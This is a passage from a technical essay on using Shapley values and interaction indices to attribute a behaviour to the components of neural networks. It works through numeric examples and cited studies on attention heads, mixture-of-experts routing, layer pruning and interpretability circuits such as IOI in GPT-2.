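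The players can also be parts of a single head. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a head's effect among its query, key and values by running the head with every combination of clean and corrupted versions of the three. Chen, Plaat and van Stein divide a head's credit equally among these parts by convention, whereas the Shapley shares depend on how much each part changes between the prompts. Suppose a query rises from 1 to 3 and a key from 2 to 4, so that their product rises from 2 to 12. The query adds 4 if it changes first and 8 if it changes second, while the key adds 2 if it changes first and 6 if it changes second. Averaging over the two orders gives the query 6 of the total increase of 10 and the key 4.

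### Experts

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied multi-perturbation analysis to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. The model has 32 layers with eight experts each, and a router in each layer sends every token to two of the eight. Dixit and colleagues estimated a Shapley value for each of the 256 experts.

One version of the method also works when a network's output isn't a single score. It ablates combinations of components to produce a map of each component's contributions across thousands of pixels, tokens or logits. Because the Shapley value is additive, a component's share of any sum of these outputs is the sum of the corresponding entries in its map.

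Zhang (2026), in *SHAPE*, also ranks experts, in newer models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, but without ablating any of them. Here v(S) is the number of times the router selects a particular combination of experts. The scores therefore take little compute to calculate, and the pruned models remained fairly accurate after losing 20 or 40 percent of their experts. But a router may often choose an expert that makes little difference to the answer. Zhang also acknowledges that the scores are not exact Shapley values, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to them.

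### Exact calculation and sampling

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^n sets of components, which is feasible when n is small but not for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. *Circuit Fingerprints* needs 2³ = 8 runs per head. Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, tested all 256 combinations of the eight heads in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. The exact values correlated at 0.84 with the effects of ablating one head at a time, so single ablations roughly showed the pattern, but their effects did not add up to the total. Yang notes that exact values still depend on the choice of components, score and baseline.

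Most researchers therefore sample random orders of the components. For each order, they add or remove the components one at a time and record each change in the score. One order requires about n evaluations and produces one measurement for every component. The measurements from one order always add up to v(all) − v(none), so their averages across orders do too, however few orders the researcher samples.

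A researcher can add Mixtral's 256 experts in 256! orders, a number with 507 digits, but the number of possible orders has no direct effect on the accuracy of the estimate. If a component's measurements have a standard deviation σ, the standard error after sampling t orders is σ / √t. Suppose the researcher divides an accuracy of 88 percent among the 256 experts, an average of 0.34 points each, and σ is 2 points. After 1,000 orders, the standard error is 0.06 points, which is small enough to identify an expert worth 3 points but not to rank two experts worth 0.30 and 0.35. Halving the error would take four times as many orders.

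Held and Yang used a stricter guarantee that doesn't assume the errors follow a bell curve. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the true value by no more than

σ × √(2 ln(3/δ) / t) + 3R ln(3/δ) / t,

where R is the range of possible measurements. They set R to 1 and δ to 0.1. With σ = 0.02 and t = 1,000, the bound is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Most of this comes from the second term, which allows for rare, very large effects that the sample may have missed.

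Researchers can save time by sampling only where it affects their conclusions. Held and Yang wanted to find harmful heads, so they stopped sampling a head once its value was almost certainly positive. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the top 100 filters, so they kept sampling only the filters that might fall on either side of the cutoff. In a test on the smaller network, this reduced the number of samples about tenfold, and the values had a rank correlation of 0.99 with those from ordinary sampling.

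Another shortcut is to remove components in a random order and stop early. Ghorbani and Zou stop when the network's performance has collapsed, assuming that the remaining filters would add almost nothing. Held and Yang stop when fewer than half of the heads remain, to focus on heads' effects in a mostly intact model. Stopping this early changes the quantity they estimate. If we averaged only over the larger sets in the synergistic system, A and B would get their losses on removal, 9 and 6, and the shares would again add up to 150 percent.

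### Gradient approximations

Even with these savings, sampling requires a lot of compute. With 1,000 orders, GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take about 144,000 runs per prompt, and a circuit made of connections instead of heads has far more parts. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) treats whole layers as players but still considers exact values infeasible, and estimates them using a surrogate.

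Many circuit studies use gradients instead, because a single backward pass calculates them for every component. Attribution patching multiplies a component's gradient by the difference between its clean and corrupted outputs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this method because ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching approximates the effect of patching one component while leaving the others alone, so even a perfect approximation would not be a Shapley value.

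The approximation can also be poor. In preliminary tests for *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, gradient methods did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. The researchers instead patched attention heads one by one and kept every MLP layer in the circuit to limit computation.

Held and Yang avoided gradients for a different reason. A common measure of a head's importance uses only the size of the gradient, which can be large for harmful heads as well as helpful ones. When they used this measure to select heads for removal, accuracy in Greek fell from 75.4 to 72.8 percent, whereas removing the same number of heads by Shapley value raised it to 76.3 percent. In Chinese, however, both methods reached 77.2 percent.

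Gradient methods do not always need less computation than Shapley values. Ghorbani and Zou compared their Shapley method with neuron conductance, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual one, and found that the two needed about the same amount. Removing 30 filters chosen by Shapley value reduced Inception-v3 to guessing, while the same drop required removing about twice as many filters chosen by conductance.

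## What Shapley shares cannot tell you

The Shapley value divides the score the same way for all three two-component systems from the first section, although removing A affects them very differently.

| System | A's share | B's share | Interaction | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 65% | 35% | 0 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Synergistic | 65% | 35% | 5 | 9 | 6 |
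| Redundant | 65% | 35% | −5 | 4 | 1 |

The shares can't show whether removing A would eliminate most of the behavior, as in the synergistic system, or less than half of it, as in the redundant one. With two components, a share is the average of the gain on restoration and the loss on removal, so the interaction cancels out. In points,

- loss on removal = share + interaction / 2
- gain on restoration = share − interaction / 2.

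A component's share therefore puts no limit on how much removing it lowers the score. Suppose A alone lowers the score from 0 to −5, B alone raises it to 5, and both together raise it to 10. A contributes −5 if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, so its share is 0, yet removing it halves the score. Or suppose A alone scores 13, B alone scores 10, and both together also score 10. A's share is then 65 percent, but removing it leaves the score unchanged.

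Shapley shares lose more information as the number of components grows. Ten components have 1,023 combinations in which at least one works, each with its own score, and the Shapley value reduces those scores to ten numbers.

A similar gap between shares and losses appears in large models. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated Shapley values for every attention and MLP layer of Llama 3 70B. The top three layers received 37 percent of the total, or about 12 percent each, but removing a single layer with a high share could reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values alone do not show how performance degrades when layers are missing, so they also ablated the layers one at a time.

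### Predicting interventions from shares

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a related result for input features, such as a loan applicant's income or the pixels of an image. Most machine learning research on Shapley values concerns such features, not internal components. In their setup, a user knows only a feature's share and has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Whatever rule the user follows, the worst-case rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses add up to at most 100 percent, which a coin toss also achieves.

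The theorem covers any method that produces shares adding up to the total and, in an additive model, bases each feature's share only on that feature's own term. The Shapley value meets both conditions. The proof relies on a share also depending on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input in question. Changing the model only far from that input can give a feature any share without changing how the model responds to small changes in the feature.

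The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously and that the model may be any of a wide class of functions, so it doesn't apply directly to a component that researchers only switch on or off. But the equations above lead to the same conclusion, because for any two shares and any loss on removal, we can construct a two-component system that has them.

Scaling a component's output up or down is closer to the theorem's setting. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with output 2 − (x − 1)². Compared with a baseline of x = 0, an input of x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 2, so its share is positive, but any further increase in x lowers the output. If x were the factor by which a researcher multiplies a head's output, amplifying the head because its share is positive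 would lower the model's output.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem occurs in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tried to use feature shares to predict how the outputs would respond to changes. A popular method based on Shapley values performed close to random guessing. They recommend testing the model directly on the change of interest. For a component, this means ablating it and recording the new score, which takes much less computation than estimating its Shapley value.

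### Counting one component as two

Suppose a behavior scores 10 if components A and B both work and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each gets 50 percent. Now suppose B is an MLP layer that works only if two of its neurons both work. If a researcher counts these neurons as separate components, there are three necessary components, and each gets a third of the score. A's share falls from 50 to 33 percent, although nothing in the network has changed. If the layer needed nine neurons, A's share would be 10 percent.

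A's share can also rise to 67 percent if B consists of two heads that can replace each other and we count the heads separately. A is then in the position of the left glove in Shapley's market.

| How the researcher counts B | A's share |
|---|---|
| One component | 50% |
| Two parts, both necessary | 33% |
| Two parts, either sufficient | 67% |

Kumar and colleagues derive the last of these changes for duplicate input features. If B counts once, A's share is half of what A adds alone plus half of what it adds to B. If B and an exact copy of it count as two features, the weights become one third and two thirds. They point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures because only one included a redundant feature.

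### Owen values and the choice of groups

If the researcher declares B's parts to be a group, the Owen value keeps A's share the same when B is divided. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. With three necessary components, A, B1 and B2, the Shapley value uses all six orders, and A arrives last in two of them. The Owen value excludes the two orders in which A arrives between B1 and B2, so A is last in two of the remaining four. Its share returns to 50 percent, and B1 and B2 get 25 percent each. The worked formulas in *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) give the same result.

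But a researcher has to choose the groups, and grouping A with B1 instead would give A 25 percent and B2 50 percent. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that each grouping of the players creates a different game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable.

In some fields, the subject matter suggests which features to group. Chen and colleagues study credit scoring, where a lender might record how many payments were overdue for less than three months and how many for longer. The lender could convey the same information by recording the total number overdue and the number overdue for longer. In their toy model, either an applicant's 40 long-overdue payments or the applicant's income is enough to move the output from about 0 to about 1. With the first way of recording payments, the payment features together get a 50 percent share and income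 gets the other 50. With the second, both payment features equal 40 and either is enough to move the output, so together they get 67 percent and income gets 33. Treating the payment features as one group gives them 50 percent either way.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also favors assigning shares to groups. It proves that shares for individual features can't represent some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for group shares.

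Transformers have no equally obvious grouping. Layers are natural units of the architecture, but the IOI circuit's third name mover is in layer 10 along with a negative name mover, so grouping by layer would combine heads that do opposite things. Grouping heads by function would keep the name movers together, but researchers learn those functions from the kind of circuit analysis that the shares are supposed to summarize.

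*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports the same dependence in a method that applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. For a product of three inputs, all equal to 1, the method gives shares of 25, 25 and 50 percent if the network multiplies the first two inputs together and then multiplies the result by the third. If the network starts with the last two, the shares are 50, 25 and 25 percent. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a defect because both networks compute the same function. The objection is weaker for internal components, since a researcher who studies a mechanism wants to know how the network arranges its computation.

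### Shares and the baseline

A Shapley value also depends on the baseline, like any other result of ablation. Suppose an attention head's query is 3 and its key is 4, so their product is 12. With a baseline of zero for both, the product is 0 if either is ablated, so each gets 6. If the baseline is instead each one's average over prompts, and the query is 3 on every prompt while the key averages 0, the split changes. Ablating the query then has no effect, so the query gets 0 and the key gets all 12.

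The baseline also determines the sum of the shares. In the earlier example, the intact model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores −4, so the shares add up to 8 points, twice the intact model's score.

Even a fixed baseline doesn't make the shares unique if outputs can change gradually. Shapley's theorem assumes that each player is either present or absent. Sundararajan and Najmi compare this approach with integrated gradients, which raises all inputs together from the baseline and credits each with its effect along the way. For the cube of the sum of two inputs, 5 and 1, the total is 216. Shapley's method gives the inputs 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives them 180 and 36. Both methods satisfy the four axioms, and Sundararajan and Najmi need further axioms to distinguish them. The same choice arises inside a network, because researchers can remove a component's output vector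 all at once or gradually.

### States the network never enters

To calculate a Shapley value, researchers have to run the network in states it never enters in ordinary use. The Shapley value gives the same total weight to each possible number of other working components, from none to all. For a head in GPT-2 small, half the weight therefore goes to models in which more than half of the other 143 heads are missing, and only 7 percent goes to models missing fewer than ten.

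Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by never removing more than four layers, because accuracy falls to guessing when many are missing. They acknowledge that this inflates the values but argue that the ranking remains accurate. They report that the top four layers of Llama 3 70B contribute 47.6 percent of performance, but this figure comes from nearly intact versions of the model, so it isn't the share that Shapley's axioms determine. For mixture-of-experts models, Zhang's pruning method avoids the problem differently, by counting only the combinations of experts that the router selects in use.

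Kumar and colleagues raised the same objection about input features. If a model's third input is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone creates an input unlike any in the training data, and the model's response may have little to do with what it learned. For components, a realistic baseline solves only part of the problem. Even if every replacement output comes from a real prompt, as McGrath and colleagues prefer, combining some heads' outputs from one prompt with other heads' outputs from another may put the model in an unnatural state.

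Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that combining parts of natural activations can produce an unnatural one. In their example, a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its center. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, because the intervention may then produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

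Some recent evidence suggests that the misleading cases are rare. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces a test for interventions that succeed only because they push neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions were of this kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one method that searches for an effective intervention on subject-verb agreement. The test is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. The interventions also changed the residual stream at only one position in one layer, which disturbs the model much less than ablating dozens of heads, so the results offer limited reassurance about Shapley values.

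### Causal order

The symmetry axiom ignores whether one component supplies another's input. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) make this criticism about input features in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information and get equal shares, but we might prefer to credit only the cause. Frye and colleagues drop the axiom and let the researcher decide how much weight to give each order in which features are added.

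One test of asymmetric Shapley values used a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The test placed age, sex, race and native country before features that they may influence, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because the asymmetric value also credits sex for the information it gives about the later features.

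However, the shares are no longer unique, because the three remaining axioms permit any weighting of the orders. In the synergistic system, A gets 40 percent if it always comes first, 90 percent if it always comes last, and anything in between for a mixture. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for calculating Shapley values, notes that the asymmetric version also requires the user to know at least a partial causal ordering. Causal Shapley values, another version, also require the user to say which features are subject to confounding. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

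In a transformer, the architecture supplies much of this knowledge, since earlier layers affect later ones and never the reverse. But the researcher still has to decide whether to put causes before or after their effects. Frye and colleagues put causes first to favor explanations in terms of root causes, but this can do the opposite inside a network. Suppose an S-inhibition head and a name mover are both necessary for the right answer. If the S-inhibition head comes first, it adds nothing while the name mover remains ablated, so the name mover gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to the S-inhibition head. The network differs from a case like predicting income, where a person's sex is informative even when nothing else is known, because an early head may have no effect until the later heads are working.

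### Objections specific to input features

Some published criticisms of Shapley values apply less to network components than to input features. Many methods for input features define v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known values in S. A feature can then get credit without affecting the model. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the output is y², but an unused feature x happens to identify the same rare case as y, so each gets half the credit. In a model of diabetes, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output but still received shares. Ablation avoids this error because it changes the component itself, so a component that never affects the score gets a share of 0.

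Sundararajan and Najmi argue that there are so many ways to set up the game that they make "the uniqueness result meaningless", and this broader complaint does apply to components. The uniqueness theorem guarantees one set of shares for each function v, but the researcher determines v by choosing the components, score, prompts and baseline.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) considers functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. It calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in no minimal set of features that guarantees the output, and proves that irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones. An irrelevant network component can at least receive a substantial share. Suppose the score is 1 whenever component A works, and that when A is ablated, the score is 1 without component B and 0 with it. B can't affect the score when A works, but its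 Shapley value is −0.5, equal in magnitude to A's 0.5.

### Ranking and pruning

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that an average over many contexts is a legitimate summary, as Freese argued for heritability. The average is especially useful for ranking components or choosing which to prune (remove permanently to make a model smaller). A component with a low average effect is a reasonable candidate for pruning even if its effect varies across contexts.

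The evidence for this use is good. Dixit and colleagues ranked Mixtral's 256 experts by Shapley share on simple arithmetic, then removed experts and tested the model on word problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14 percent, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* reports similar success with the layers of Llama 2 7B. It measures the damage from pruning by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 12 layers removed, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 38 when the layers were chosen by estimated Shapley value and 58 with the best competing method. With only three layers removed, that competing method did slightly better, at 14.2 against 14.7.

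The same paper also shows why no ranking can be right for every purpose. The least damaging single layer to remove was layer 27, but the least damaging pair was layers 10 and 11. No ranking can put layer 27 last and also put layers 10 and 11 in the last two places. Choosing the wrong pair makes little difference here, since removing layers 27 and 10 gave a perplexity of 15.45, compared with 15.43 for layers 10 and 11.

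Pruning depends only on the order of the shares, so squaring every positive share would produce the same pruned model. A researcher can therefore accept all these results without accepting that four layers contribute 47.6 percent of a model's performance.

### Lewontin's objection and the axioms

The Shapley value removes part of the dependence on frequencies that Lewontin complained about, though the mix of prompts still matters. It does this by fixing the weight of each combination of players, and that choice of weights is a convention. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of other players, while the Banzhaf value, which Naudot and colleagues also describe, gives equal weight to each combination of them. In the glove market, the Banzhaf value gives the left glove 75 percent and each right glove 25 percent. These shares violate the efficiency axiom because they add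 up to 125 percent, but someone who only wants an average effect has no reason to require a total of 100.

His deeper objection was that a joint product has no natural division. The equal division of the 5 points of synergy comes from the symmetry axiom, and no experiment on the system could reveal that 2.5 of those points came from A. The rule gives half the credit for Lewontin's wall to the man who mixes the mortar and half to the man who lays the bricks, however long each works. If a third man is also needed to carry the mortar, the bricklayer's share falls to one third, even if he lays the same bricks as before.

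An equal split makes sense for the players Shapley had in mind, who have earned money together and can agree on a way to divide it that seems fair. But a claim about causal responsibility is supposed to describe the network, and an agreement among researchers can't make it true. The Shapley value therefore doesn't answer Lewontin's objection, which now applies to the axioms. It does make the conventions explicit, so researchers who adopt the same ones will get the same shares. If A's effect is the same whichever other components work, the grouping and the order don't affect its share. But this is Lewontin's additive exception, and a researcher could then find A's share by removing it once.

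## Reporting interactions alongside or in place of shares

If the network doesn't determine how to divide a score, a researcher can publish the undivided scores. The fullest report is a table of v(S) for every set S of components, the counterpart of Lewontin's norm of reaction. For two components, the table has four entries: 0, 4, 1 and 10 for the synergistic system, and 0, 9, 6 and 10 for the redundant one. Reporting only the two Shapley shares would save little space and would hide the difference between the systems, because the shares are the same for both.

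### The full table of scores

Readers can use the table to calculate the loss on removal, the gain on restoration or the Shapley value, and to look up the effect of any ablation it covers. Splitting a component into parts adds rows without changing the existing ones, but the split can change another component's Shapley share from 50 percent to 33 or 67 percent. The table still depends on the prompts, the score and the baseline. Its entries are usually averages over prompts, so a careful report would also give the spread across prompts.

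The table's size is the main obstacle, because each additional component doubles the number of rows. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit fit into five groups: the heads that detect the repeated name (duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads), S-inhibition heads, name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers. Five groups have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the table takes 32 runs per prompt. Treating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small separately would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs per prompt, which is infeasible.

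Running time limits how many components can be tested in every combination. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of their ten IOI heads, on five samples of 30 prompts, in about 21 minutes on one CPU. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about 1.7 seconds to score one combination of heads in an 8-billion-parameter model on 120 questions. At that speed, testing every combination would take less than a minute for five groups, half an hour for ten, and about three weeks for 20.

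Grouping hides any interaction within a group. For example, duplicate-token and induction heads can partly replace each other, but they are always ablated together in the five-group table. To cover every head separately, a researcher can report each head's gain and loss, which takes 290 runs per prompt for GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using the difference between gain and loss as a diagnostic. A large difference suggests that the head's effect depends on the rest of the model. A small difference is less conclusive, because the effect may still change when some but not all of the other heads are ablated.

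### Three interaction indices

An interaction index summarizes the table with one number for each pair of components, and sometimes for larger sets. The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction of A and B over the possible states of the other components. In a system of n components, it is the sum, over all sets T that exclude A and B, of

[ |T|! × (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(T, A and B) − v(T and A) − v(T and B) + v(T) ].

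*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains these weights with random orders. We treat A and B as a single player, add it and the other components in a random order, and measure the interaction between A and B given the components added before them. The result also equals A's Shapley value when B always works minus A's Shapley value when B is always ablated.

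With only two components, T is always empty, so the index is their interaction. It is 0 for the additive system, 5 for the synergistic one and −5 for the redundant one, which distinguishes the three systems even though their shares are identical. Since v(none) is 0, the two shares and the index are enough to reconstruct each system's table of scores. For example, A alone scores 6.5 − 5/2 = 4 in the synergistic system and 6.5 + 5/2 = 9 in the redundant one.

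However, if the components interact, the two shares and the index don't add up to the total score of 10. In the synergistic system, they add up to 15 because the shares already include the 5 points of synergy. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to avoid this double counting. The researcher first chooses the largest size of set to report. If that is two, each component gets its gain when restored alone, and each pair gets its interaction given the components that arrive before both, averaged over all orders. In the synergistic system, A then gets 4, B gets 1 and the pair gets 5, which add up to 10.

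*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead assigns a number to each component and pair to predict v(S) for every set S. The prediction is the sum of the numbers for the components and pairs inside S. The numbers minimize a weighted sum of squared errors, with exact matches required for v(none) and v(all). If the researcher reports only single components, the result is the Shapley value. *TT-FSI* (2026), which develops a faster way to calculate the index, notes that the fit is perfect if no interaction involves more components than the report allows. For two components, Faith-Shap therefore also gives 4, 1 and 5.

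### Dividing a three-way interaction

The indices disagree more when an interaction involves more components than the largest group reported. Suppose three components together score 12, and any smaller set scores 0. The whole score is a three-way interaction, but a report limited to single components and pairs has no term for it.

| Index | Each component | Each pair | Sum of all six numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
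| Shapley interaction index | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | −2 | 6 | 12 |

The Shapley interaction index credits the pairs with 18 points in total, more than the system ever scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize it for amplifying interactions. Their own index, Shapley-Taylor, assigns the three-way effect entirely to the pairs. Faith-Shap gives each component a negative number to improve its predictions when only some components work. It predicts −2 when one component works and 2 when two work, while using the Shapley-Taylor numbers in the same way would predict 0 and 4. The correct score is 0 in both cases.

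No experiment can determine which row is right. Shapley's axioms extend naturally to interactions, but, as Tsai and colleagues explain, many indices satisfy all the extended axioms, so each proposal needs a further requirement to single one out. The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency and adds a rule for deriving values for larger sets from those for smaller ones. Shapley-Taylor forbids crediting a smaller set with a larger set's interaction unless the smaller set has the maximum size reported. Tsai and colleagues object that this favors the largest sets reported too much. They require the best fit instead, but this still requires choosing the weights.

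Even for one index, the numbers depend on the largest set size reported. If the report includes triplets in this example, both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap assign all 12 points to the triplet and 0 to everything else, so the number for each pair falls from 4 or 6 to 0 although the network has not changed. Including larger sets reduces this problem but soon makes the report unreadable. A report on the 26 heads of the IOI circuit has 351 numbers if it stops at pairs and 2,951 if it stops at triplets.

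### Interactions that cancel

Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed number is the wrong way to summarize a pair's interaction. Part of their case is the parity task described earlier, in which each pair of bits has an interaction of 0 or 50 points, depending on the third bit. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 25. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair 0 if the report includes triplets. Aghilar and colleagues object that the pair numbers either leave out the three-way effect or distort it. But the triplet's own number would show that effect in full, so this example is mainly an argument against reporting only pairs.

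Cancellation is a more general problem. In this invented system, a third component, C, determines how A and B interact.

| | Neither A nor B | A only | B only | Both | Interaction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| C working | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 | −4 |

A and B depend on each other when C is ablated but can largely replace each other when C works. The Shapley interaction index weights these two cases equally, so they cancel and the index is 0, the same as for two components that never interact. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the case where C is ablated twice the weight of the other and comes to 1.3.

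Synergy and redundancy also nearly cancel between the induction head and the three name movers in Aghilar and colleagues' experiment. Over these pairs, the strongest synergy in any state of the other heads averages 0.201, and the strongest redundancy averages 0.203. Aghilar and colleagues therefore report both.

They also describe each head by three of its marginal effects: the lowest across all states of the other heads, the effect when the head works alone, and the highest across those states. The lowest effect is called the head's uniqueness. Redundancy is the effect alone minus the lowest effect, and synergy is the highest effect minus the effect alone. In the synergistic two-component system, A has a uniqueness of 4, no redundancy and a synergy of 5. In the redundant system, A has a uniqueness of 4, a redundancy of 5 and no synergy. The figures for three of the ten IOI heads are less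 clear-cut.

| Head | Role | Lowest effect | Effect alone | Highest effect | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| Layer 10, head 0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |

Head 0 in layer 10 looks harmful on its own but adds 0.783 in its best state. Extreme values like this don't depend on how often each state occurs, so they avoid Lewontin's objection about frequencies. However, an effect found in a single state counts as much as one found in every state, and picking the largest of many noisy measurements tends to exaggerate the effect.

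The label "redundancy" can mislead too. A head that only duplicates others should add nothing when those others are working, but head 6 in layer 9 lowers the score by 1.214 in its worst state. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to all 26 heads, one negative name mover raised the score by 1.052 alone and lowered it by 2.016 in another state. This gives it a redundancy of 3.068, but most of that comes from its effect reversing, not from other heads doing the same job.

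The method also identified synergy more reliably than redundancy in a test with a known answer. Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on data with eight inputs, including one redundant pair and several inputs that matter only in combination. Across pairs, measured synergy correlated with the true pattern at 0.91, but measured redundancy correlated at only 0.26.

### Methods that assume few interactions matter

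With more than about 20 components, researchers have to estimate interactions from a sample of the table's rows. Each interaction combines four scores, so their errors can accumulate, as Wahlsten warned about the analysis of variance. In a network, researchers can partly remedy this by measuring all four scores in the same state of the other components. For the 45 pairs among the ten IOI heads, Aghilar and colleagues found that this reduced the variance of the estimate by a median factor of 886, compared with choosing a separate state for each score.

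Sampling each pair separately is still slow, and there are far more triplets and larger sets than pairs. Sparse methods assume that only a few interactions are large, and try to find them without testing each one. *SPEX* (2025) chooses in advance which inputs to hide, using ideas from error-correcting codes, which locate a few errors in a long message from a limited number of checks. It can handle over 1,000 inputs, such as the words of a film review. With 100 inputs, there are about 79 million sets of up to five, but SPEX needs only about 20,000 runs of the model. It can fail if many interactions matter.

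Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs about tenfold by further assuming that large interactions usually include smaller ones that also matter. They checked this on 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they dropped one input at a time from each important interaction, the remaining set was also important in over 80 percent of cases on average.

ProxySPEX runs the model with random halves of the inputs hidden and trains a series of small decision trees to predict the output, with each tree correcting errors left by the previous ones. It then converts the trees into a sum of separate effects and interactions and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to predict the outputs almost as well as the full sum. On four datasets, the method was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful to the model's outputs than a purely additive approximation.

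These tests, like those of SPEX, all concern inputs, but Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three groups of three layers, with 96 heads per group, and defined v(S) as accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions. For each group, they tested 5,000 random combinations of heads out of about 8 × 10^28, which took roughly two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the resulting pruned models were consistently more accurate than those pruned using an additive model or the best of 5,000 random sets.

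This is good evidence that interactions among heads matter for pruning, but their strengths are harder to interpret. Butler and colleagues report that interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, make up more of the "spectral energy" in late layers than in early ones. This energy is the variance of the score when each head is active half of the time. It therefore depends on that frequency and, like the variance shares discussed earlier, doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

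The ablation procedure may also create some of the interactions. After setting the removed heads to zero, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. If half of a layer's heads remain, their combined output doubles. So each head's effect depends on how many others in its layer remain, even if the heads don't otherwise interact. This could inflate the interactions within layers, though it doesn't obviously explain why they grow with depth.

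The assumption that large interactions include smaller ones is also untested for heads. It holds for AND and OR gates, because each input has an average effect across the states of the others. It fails for a crossing pattern like the one in Lewontin's argument, where A raises the score when B is absent and lowers it by the same amount when B is present. A then has no average effect, despite the strong interaction. Butler and colleagues' trees performed poorly in simulations where large interactions contained no smaller ones.

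### Triplets in a model of cells

A report could cover only pairwise interactions if interactions among three or more components were always small. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes one of the few systematic tests of this, in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov chose eight triplets of sparse autoencoder features, each with features from layers 0, 5 and 11. He ablated the features singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured the change in features at layer 17.

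The joint effect averaged 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. In 5,000 cases, each pairing a triplet with an affected feature, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 4,703 and larger in only 7. Kendiukhov describes the smaller joint effects as redundancy and the larger ones as synergy. But these effects are losses from an intact model, so a smaller joint effect indicates synergy and a larger one indicates redundancy, as the two-component systems show.

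| System | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Synergistic | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Redundant | 5 | 10 | 2 |

A ratio below 1 therefore indicates synergy in the sense used here. If the features were copies that could replace one another, removing one would do little damage and removing all of them would do much more, so the ratio would be above 1. A chain is a more natural explanation for a ratio below 1, since the features come from successive layers and, in seven of the eight triplets, from the same biological pathway. If each feature only passed a signal to the next, removing any one would do as much damage as removing all three, and the ratio would be 1/3.

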